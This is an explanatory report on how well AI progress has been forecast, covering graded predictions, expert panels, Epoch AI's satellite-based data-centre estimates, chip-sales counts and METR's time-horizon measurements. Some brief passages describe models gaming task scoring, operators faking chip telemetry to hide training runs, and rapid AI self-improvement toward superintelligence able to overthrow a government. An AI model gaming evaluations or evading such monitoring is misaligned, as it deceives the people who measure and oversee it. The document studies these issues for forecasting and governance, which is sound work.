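The 65% is an average by category, which the authors chose because they think compute is a weaker indicator of how fast AI is progressing than other measures. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned compute, where growth was mostly on schedule, so counting each prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%.

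The SWE-bench forecast missed because its assumptions about the rate of progress were wrong. It started from the known best score of 72% and predicted a gain of 13 points within months, but the gain was 2.5. Forecasters in a survey on AI progress in 2025 also guessed too high, with a median forecast of 88% for the end of the year, when the actual score was 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* lists their reasons. Some expected labs to tune their models for the test, and others reasoned that once scores start rising steeply, they usually climb quickly to the ceiling. The same forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a hacking test, so applying the same correction to every forecast would not have helped.

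The scenario's figure for how much AI was speeding up software research had a different fault, a starting value that was too high. The forecasters later lowered their estimate for early 2025, so their estimate for the end of that year was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. One of the graders commented on the AI blog Second Thoughts that the item scored badly mostly because of this revision, and much less because the speed-up had grown slowly.

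A measurement that could have corrected this error arrived three months late. In July 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Surveys of users had therefore been unreliable on the quantity that mattered most to the scenario. The trial soon became dated, since it covered one kind of programmer using the tools of early 2025, and by November 2026 METR's evaluators inside Anthropic were describing a large acceleration due mostly to AI.

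Two other forecasts were hard to grade even after their dates had passed. Progress on METR's measure of the coding tasks that AI can complete was 1.04 times as fast as the central curve from the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error. The forecasters also guess that no company had done a training run much larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 of February 2025, but they are extremely uncertain because companies no longer disclose the size of their runs.

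### A year's progress in three weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest software task AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, AI had made more than four-fifths of the gain that the median expert expected by the end of December.

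This is almost entirely a state error, because the panel's starting figure came from published tests, which lagged behind the models that companies had already built. The panel expected the record to multiply by about 2.3 over the rest of the year. If they had applied the same growth to Mythos's result, they would have predicted about 7 hours. Having that result a few weeks earlier would have doubled the forecast without changing anyone's view of how fast AI improves.

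The panel's longer forecasts also contain model error, or at least rest on a model that departs sharply from the recent trend. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2030. If task length keeps doubling every four to seven months, the rate in the UN panel's report, AI would progress from Mythos's result to eight-hour tasks in six to ten months.

The experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people across most work, was 2050, later than the 2023 survey's 2047 despite more than two years of rapid progress, but the two questions differ. The panel's AGI must outperform nine in ten professionals at almost all desk work, be on sale, and cost at most five times as much as human labour. The question resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that it exists. Questions settled by other people's opinions are easy to misread.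 Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute had to revise its launch report after a reader found an error in how it had presented one.

### Mathematics and a change of mind

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025 on the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million reward. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. About a year after the survey, AI solved one of the problems in 88 hours.

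A single event cannot show which experts were well calibrated, but their scores on it can differ widely. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast error, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. If the event happens, a forecast of 81% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49.

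These results helped change the mind of Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast. As a guest on the Limitless Podcast, he had earlier put a 60% chance on AGI by 2040. Early in 2026 he still thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

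The new forecast rests partly on better information about how much AI companies use AI in their own research. Anthropic had disclosed in September that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI had published figures showing that the researchers who used AI coding help most increased their use from about $1,000 to over $7,000 a day over one summer. If the companies had released such numbers monthly, outsiders could have seen the change as it happened.

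Most of Patel's revision concerns the model of AI research behind the forecast. AI's progress in mathematics had been public all along. AI reached a gold-medal standard in 2025, solved some open problems early in 2026, and then solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel now argues that AI research resembles the mathematics AI is best at, because it consists largely of well-defined problems with checkable answers, and persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields help. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability, and that AI companies care about what works and need little new theory. No mathematical result can settle whether the analogy holds, and Patel's new date is as untested as the old one.

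Other forecasters also revised their dates during 2026. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how events overtook an explanation of why forecasts were getting later, just as the research for it was finishing. In February, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029. By November, Kokotajlo thought AI would probably automate all of AI research in 2027. AI forecasters have no equivalent of data assimilation, which weather forecasters use to combine new observations with earlier forecasts, and they may be giving too much weight to the latest news, whether it suggests faster or slower progress.

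### Many indicators, checked often

The RAND report offers the fullest plan for improving forecasts. Large language models wrote most of its text, which the human authors then checked and revised. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasters cannot learn how reliable they are on AGI, because no forecast of it has come due, and that the benchmarks they mainly rely on lose their usefulness. Within two years of release, leading benchmarks often become so easy that they no longer separate the top models. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, against about 90% for human experts. Most leading models have since scored in the high 80s. Scores may also reflect memorised answers. In one study, GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU questions 57% of the time.

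A saturated test can still contain useful questions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in biology benchmarks were no longer informative, but that recent gains were concentrated in a set of harder ones. Publishing results for each task would therefore preserve more of a benchmark's value than publishing a single average.

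Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to watch many imperfect indicators in near real time and look for agreement among them, much as financial traders do. They suggest tracking time horizons, scores on private tests, and researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them. They also want AI companies to record in a standard format how much of their research AI does, such as its share of coding and experiments, so that they could later share the figures with regulators. Forecasters would also compete on questions that resolve within six to 24 months. The case for speed is strong because four leading companies released major models within 25 days in late 2025, and the panel's forecast of task lengths was nearly out of date before its survey had closed.

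The plan is weaker on which indicators to fund. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends and capital investment as highly robust signals and specific predicted dates as poor ones. Their ratings reflect how consistent and independent each signal is, and they state that the ratings do not measure predictive accuracy. A consistent, independent signal may still not improve a forecast, and testing whether it does would require the equivalent of a data-denial experiment.

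Short-range forecasting contests may not show whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament and their estimates of existential risk. The questions that resolve in 2030 will be a better test. Sarma and colleagues concede that if AGI arrives within a few years, most of what they recommend would come too late.

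### Disagreement over the same evidence

Better observation would not make forecasters agree. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion.

In late November 2026, Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, both of whom knew about the year's results in mathematics (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that within about three years AI will improve itself so rapidly that it surpasses every human expert, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. An earlier podcast episode with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still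 30 Years Away*, which implies a much later date, so new evidence seems to have moved him, though the two dates may refer to different things. Paul Christiano, a veteran AI safety researcher, is closer to Kokotajlo. He estimates a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

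Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how far AI could improve itself if AI companies had a fixed stock of chips and real-world data. Better AI would use that stock more efficiently to produce still better AI, until the gains ran out. Kokotajlo thinks this feedback loop would probably go far enough to remove most of the limitations of current systems. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to be confident of that. Measurements inside companies, with growth in compute separated out, would show whether the loop had started, but could not show in advance where it would stop.

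Shared evidence closes such a gap slowly. Suppose one forecaster gives rapid self-improvement a 20% chance and another gives it 50%, which are odds of 1 to 4 and 1 to 1. Evidence that both consider four times likelier if rapid self-improvement is coming than if it is not would raise their estimates to 50% and 80%, still 30 points apart. Evidence a hundred times likelier would raise them to 96% and 99%. This assumes that they agree on how strong the evidence is, which forecasters often dispute.

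Some disagreement comes from people seeing different things, and better observation could reduce it. The first objection in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) is from a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the gains Patel describes. An office worker and someone inside an AI company see different parts of the same technology, and neither has figures for the other's part.

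Disagreement about dates also matters less for some decisions than it appears to. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that even the lower probability is high enough for governments to need a serious plan. We can soon check their predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

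## Counting chips and data centres: the Epoch AI hub

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how far AI could improve itself on a fixed stock of chips. Outsiders can measure that stock better than most things about AI, because the chips sit in huge buildings that need power and cooling. Epoch AI keeps a free public database of these buildings, the AI Data Centers hub. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes the launch with 13 American sites. A year later, its *AI Data Centers* listed 96 sites, whose computing equipment can together draw up to 15.1 gigawatts (GW), compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

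### Finding a site

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news stories, other databases and social media, and then looks for them in satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers scanned images of the county and found a large area of newly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there by their resemblance to an Amazon data centre already identified in Indiana. When the images aren't enough, the researchers use AI tools to search for documents that give an address.

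From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, so the researchers check for cooling units, backup generators and a substation. Cooling units look like rectangles with fans on top and sit around the building or on its roof. Generators form rows of plain rectangles along the walls. American substations look like grey slabs covered in boxes and cables, but in China a building often hides the substation.

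The search usually starts with a tip, so it could miss a large site that nobody had reported. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, also considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. They work much better for following construction at a known address.

### Reading images and permits

Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres wide, which is enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were built. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At an illustrative $100 per square kilometre, photographing 100 sites of five square kilometres every month would cost $600,000 a year, not including the cost of analysing the images.

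Dated images can also be used to check what companies announce. The builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, reported on 21 April 2025 that its steel structures were complete. But the Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were unfinished in an image taken 18 days earlier, and that the steel was still nearing completion in August. The company had first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the end of the first phase to December 2026. A forecaster who relied on the original date would have counted the site's chips more than a year too early.

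Permits reveal plans that images cannot show. Diesel generators pollute, so an American data centre normally needs an air quality permit, and the application gives the number and size of its generators. Companies have often bought enough backup generators to power a whole site at peak demand, so generator capacity is a guide to the site's total power. The largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup power, so Epoch AI checks the estimate against other evidence. Applications may also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned.

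### From cooling to chips

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a building's cooling capacity limits how much equipment can run inside. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. The next step is

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

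IT power is the most power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. Multiplying IT power by a ratio called peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) gives the power of the whole facility. The default ratio is 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other companies.

Power then becomes a number of chips:

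Chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead).

Chip power is the rated maximum power of the AI chip alone. Server overhead adds the ordinary processors, memory and networking around the chip, and IT overhead adds other computing equipment in the building. For non-Nvidia chips, the researchers use a combined overhead of 1.74.

The type of chip is usually a guess from the owner and the opening date. The researchers take the chips that the owner was buying about three months before the building opened and assume that those fill it. They then convert to a common unit:

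H100-equivalents = chip quantity × operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵).

The last number is the peak speed of one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that, as far as the researchers know, most leading training runs use. When a company discloses how many chips it has installed, the researchers work backwards from that count to IT power and use the result to test the cooling model.

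### The Omaha example

One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From the fans, Epoch AI estimates that the towers can remove 210.5 megawatts (MW) of heat, about 30 MW each. A permit gives an independent figure, because it puts the towers' capacity at 144,480 gallons of water a minute. Engineers allow 3 gallons a minute for each "ton" of cooling, and a cooling-tower ton is 4,396 watts:

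144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 tons × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 MW.

The two results differ by less than 1%. Getting from there to a number of chips takes three assumptions:

1. The cooling overhead is 1.1, halfway between 1 and Google's default peak PUE of 1.2. This gives an IT power of 191 MW.
2. Every chip is a TPU v7, a recent model of Google's own AI chip.
3. Each chip needs as much power as at Lake Mariner, an Anthropic site where Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* equates 210 MW with 125,600 of these chips. That is 1,672 watts per chip, including its share of the other equipment.

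The building would then hold about 114,000 chips. At 2.33 H100-equivalents each, the ratio at Lake Mariner, they amount to 267,000 H100-equivalents.

The assumption about chip type matters most, changing the result by two-thirds. The estimate of cooling is accurate to about 1%, and moving the cooling overhead across its whole range, from 1 to 1.2, lowers the result only from 294,000 to 245,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site as a whole holds a mix of older and newer chips, with 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW. At that ratio, the same building would hold only 161,000.

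Forecasts for the site depend even more on the chips. By the third quarter of 2028, its IT power is projected to rise by a factor of 1.7, to 395 MW, and its compute by a factor of 4.5, to 904,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite images and permits can support the power projection, but most of the projected growth in compute comes from an assumption about which chips Google will install.

### Coverage and accuracy

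On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the hub covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate. It implies that the total is between 1.3 and 3.3 times what the hub records.

The hub's coverage has risen from about 15% of world compute at launch to 27% in July (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*) and 44% in September (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). Much of the growth in the hub's total therefore comes from researchers adding sites that already existed. A fixed list of sites, or chip sales, would better measure the growth rate of AI compute.

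Epoch AI expects its estimate of a single site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Its cooling model was nearly exact in the two cases where the researchers obtained the true cooling capacity. Where they had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. They had tuned the model on the same data after larger initial errors, so it could be less accurate for a new kind of site. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and the model returned 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates of total power per building from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

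The hub's largest known gap is sites below 100 MW, which get less news coverage and are harder to find but together may hold a lot of compute. Some cooling is also invisible from above. A standard Amazon building has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, although the researchers expect this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms for any one building are often secret, so a forecaster can know a site's size without knowing whose models it will train.

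### How the first forecasts turned out

The hub includes a planned data centre only if construction has started and completion looks likely, so it covers only about the next two or three years. At the launch in November 2025, Epoch AI named five sites likely to pass 1 GW of total power during 2026. Readers can check this forecast against the hub's figures for IT power a year later, since total power is 20–50% higher than IT power.

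| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Total power implied in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon, New Carlisle | January | 1.2–1.6 GW |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | February | 1.1–1.4 GW |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville (borderline) | March | 0.8–0.95 GW |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | May | Below about 0.7 GW |
| OpenAI Stargate, Abilene | July | 1.0–1.2 GW |

Abilene reached this level only around the start of November, when the Epoch AI change log raised its IT power from 618 to 824 MW. Prometheus is not among the hub's five largest sites, so its IT power is below 473 MW unless the hub now lists parts of it separately. Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, was projected to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026 but had 1.1 million. All the projections that missed were too optimistic. Construction can also stop, as it did in January 2025 on the second phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin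 site.

Even so, construction data can correct a trend line. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, a pace that would triple the record in a year. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* projected in June 2026 that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projected a return to the trend after that, as large sites in Cedar Rapids and Louisiana were completed. Extending the trend would have missed this pause, but forecasters could see it a year in advance because a site that size takes at least a year to build.

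### What can be seen in China

Chinese sites are harder to study because fewer permits and company accounts are public. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. ByteDance, the largest tenant, is private and files no public accounts.

Cottier and Bye (2026) show in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* how images of cooling equipment can help identify which buildings are likely to hold AI chips. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where three zones contain nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern buildings have few cooling towers or none. AI servers can produce more than ten times as much heat in the same space as ordinary servers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the northern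 zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out. Four buildings in the other zones have dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

The images also gave clues to which buildings were running. In one, water vapour hung above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts", because a satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment and a turning blade therefore appears in several places. From these signs, along with finished buildings and parked cars, the researchers concluded that three of the four were in use by August 2026.

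Cottier and Bye estimated the chips inside from sales of Huawei chips four months before each building opened. They put the total at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power. The hub lists the four buildings at only 216 MW once all of them run, because it multiplies the 286 MW by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the Horinger area. If Huawei filled its buildings more fully than its neighbours did, the estimate is too low.

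Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how much warning a data centre's construction gives before it opens. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later, in June 2025. A sixth building was under construction in August 2026. Based on how long earlier buildings took and the pace at a similar Huawei campus, Epoch AI expects it to open around February 2028 and bring the campus to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

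A single campus reveals little about a country's total compute. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, compares two estimates of China's total. One analyst counted chip shipments, domestic production, reported smuggling and foreign cloud services, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague then estimated how much compute China's AI companies needed for their work and got 2.8 million. Their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because the second analyst knew the first result and admitted to a lot of guessing.

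Everlyn and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a rival database. The database covers more than 1,000 Chinese facilities with over 24 GW and identifies the tenants of each building, which is the information Epoch AI most often lacks. But that total includes ordinary data centres, and SemiAnalysis had not yet added a separate layer for AI capacity when it launched the Chinese database in September 2026. Outside forecasters cannot freely check the details because they are available only to paying customers.

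### Counting chips from sales

A second way to measure compute is to count the chips companies sell. Epoch AI does this for Nvidia by dividing its AI chip revenue by the chips' average price. It splits each quarter's revenue among chip models using remarks Nvidia makes when reporting results, and takes prices from analysts and the press.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since disclosed shipment totals that can be used to check the method. By October 2025, excluding China, the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so its total was 2% too low. But each Blackwell chip has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, so the estimate of compute was about 7% too low. This error is small compared with the uncertainty about what is inside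 a single building.

The method works less well for companies that make chips for themselves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates Google's purchases from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies its chips, and from a model of what each chip costs to make. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' figures. Its estimates for Amazon are the least certain. Most of its 90% intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate.

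Sales data cover the world far better than satellite images do, and they come from large, closely watched companies. They also run a few months ahead of use, since chips take time to be delivered and start running. But they give little information about where chips end up or when they start running. The two sources are not fully independent. Epoch AI uses chip sales to guess what is inside a data centre, and uses data centres to estimate how many chips SpaceXAI owns. Its researchers leave out the overlapping parts when they use one source to estimate the other, because otherwise one estimate could appear to confirm an error carried over from the other.

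Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a record of how much of the world's advanced chip production AI companies use, covering silicon wafers, the packaging that joins chips together, and high-bandwidth memory. Because these components are made before the finished chips, the estimates could add some months of warning if they were published promptly.

A forecast of AI compute depends heavily on which data series it extends. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that the total stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Both can be right, because the surge still raises the longer average. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the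 stock has to slow towards the same rate. Over two years, the faster rate multiplies the stock by about 11 and the slower one by about 6, so a forecaster who extends the longer trend may expect nearly twice as much compute as the chip industry delivers.

### Legal notice of large training runs

Sales and satellite data measure capacity, and a government can also ask developers about the training runs that use it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, applies from 10²⁶ operations. It requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but not to give notice of a training run. A 2023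 US executive order required companies to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

These thresholds are now low compared with the capacity of the largest data centres. If chips run at 40% of their peak speed during training, the Horinger campus would pass the European threshold in under two days and the Californian one in 18 days. Colossus 2 would pass the Californian one in about 32 hours. Unless developers must also report the size of a run, a notice that it crossed a threshold is therefore little help in telling whether it was ten or a thousand times over.

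Notification's main advantage is that it identifies the developer and the model, which no satellite can do. It could also come months before the public hears of the model. But the notices go to officials, so forecasters outside government learn only what officials choose to publish. Cloud companies could supply part of the missing information. ChinaTalk argues for American "know your customer" rules, like those banks follow, to show who rents advanced chips.

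### Measurements from the chips themselves

AI chips already record their own temperature, power use, clock speed, memory use and data traffic. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used once-a-second readings of this kind from Nvidia chips to tell whether a chip was training a model. The classifier was 98.2% accurate across different hardware, without access to the model or its data. Regular readings like these would show how much of the world's compute goes into building new models and how much into running existing ones.

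The result holds for operators who act in good faith. The readings come from software the operator controls, so a company could alter them or replay an old recording. Engineers have proposed chips that sign their readings, as well as probes that pick up a chip's electromagnetic emissions from outside. The probes would be harder to fool, but the emissions can also reveal the model's design, which companies want to protect.

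Some supporters of telemetry want publicly funded computing centres to be the first to publish readings from training runs whose purpose is known. One candidate is Alps, a Swiss cluster with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, where researchers trained the open model Apertus. The readings would help engineers build and test better classifiers, but they would do little for forecasters at first, because the operators who volunteered would be those whose work is already public.

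### What compute predicts

Compute data are most useful for setting limits, and few other AI data series let outsiders rule anything out a year in advance. A training run cannot use more operations than its chips can perform. At 40% of peak speed, Colossus 2 could carry out about 7 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, nearly 70 times the Californian threshold. If no larger site will open before the second half of 2027, anyone forecasting a much bigger run before then has to assume that a company links several sites, trains for longer, or gets more out of each chip.

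Actual use is often far below the limit. Companies divide a site among many jobs and customers, and the hub's data centres typically average only 60–80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. H100-equivalents also measure theoretical peak speed, and a chip short of memory or fast connections may achieve much less of it than another with the same rating.

Chip counts also miss improvements in software. Suppose that in one year training compute grows 2.5-fold and better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. Together these are worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute, and software accounts for slightly more than half of the doublings. METR's evaluators inside Anthropic found that growth in compute does not explain the company's recent acceleration, so chip counts would have missed most of it.

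The other unknown is how the chips are used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes an attempt to estimate how the leading developers split their compute between research, training and serving customers. The estimates matter to the dispute over self-improvement because a company that moves chips from serving customers to research could speed up its progress without buying more chips.

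## Collections of test results: time horizons and capability indexes

Unlike chip counts, test scores reflect better methods as well as more computing power. But a single test is of little use to a forecaster. As *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains, nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of models in 2035, because nobody has written a benchmark hard enough to challenge them. Forecasters need a scale that can still measure progress after models reach the top score on any one test. METR built one based on how long tasks take people, and Epoch AI built another by combining dozens of benchmarks.

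### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the method, which measures the length of tasks by timing people. METR hires programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the result.

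METR then gives the same tasks to the model, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. Staff first use a small practice set to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. They then run the model six times on every task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in total. Reviewers check whether the model gamed the scoring instead of doing the task. In theory the runs take a day, but breakdowns and reviews extend the process to at least one or two weeks.

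Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

In this formula, t is the time people need, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 80%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. If its 50% horizon was 16 hours, k is about 0.84, and the curve predicts success on 91% of one-hour tasks and 32% of 40-hour tasks.

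A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR hires are new to each problem, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would need less time.

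### Turning the trend into a forecast

In 2025 METR reported that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. To extend the trend, a forecaster doubles the latest horizon once for every seven months ahead.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast of this kind. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon belonged to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at about five hours. The end of 2026 was 13 months after that release, so the seven-month trend gives

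5 × 2^(13/7) ≈ 18 hours.

Cotra, who now works at METR, suspected that progress had sped up and forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too low.

The suspicion about the rate was right. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the trend with more tasks. An online essay about the update, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the doubling time for models released in 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months, or a tenfold increase a year instead of 3.3-fold. At that rate, the same calculation gives 5 × 2^(13/3.5), or about 66 hours, nearly four times the earlier result.

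The essay forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, because much of the recent gain had come from reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at practice tasks, and companies could not keep multiplying the compute they spent on it. So far the slowdown has not come. METR updated its series again in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reports that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a working week. At that rate, a horizon of five hours in November 2025 would double three times in just under 11 months, reaching 40 hours in October 2026. The faster trend therefore gave a good forecast for the year and the slower one was far too low, although METR used different sets of tasks to measure the starting and ending horizons.

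### The tasks run out

METR's January update increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026), which covers the months to February, already described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated".

On 8 May METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model succeeds at almost every task in the set, its estimated 50% horizon depends on a few of the longest tasks. Cotra adds that METR has often guessed how long those tasks take humans instead of measuring it. Estimates were much more precise a few months earlier, as the interval for Opus 4.5 in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* shows.

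| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 12.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected users | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | 6.5 |

The interval for Mythos Preview spans 2.7 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.5 months, a forecaster who starts from the bottom of the interval will date every later milestone more than nine months later than a forecaster who starts from the top. In this case, measurement is a large source of state error.

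The series then paused. Metavert checked METR's data file on 6 October and found no update logged since 8 May. METR had listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the models it had not measured. At its recent rate of growth, the true horizon would have increased about 2.6-fold over those five months.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports tests of public models on abilities relevant to AI research and concludes that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR's task set now includes much longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates. Measuring them would be expensive. At an illustrative $100 an hour, paying three people to do a two-hour task costs $600, while paying them to do a 160-hour task costs $48,000 and takes each of them a month. Raising the longest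 task from 40 hours to 160 would cover only two more doublings of models' time horizons, or about seven months of progress.

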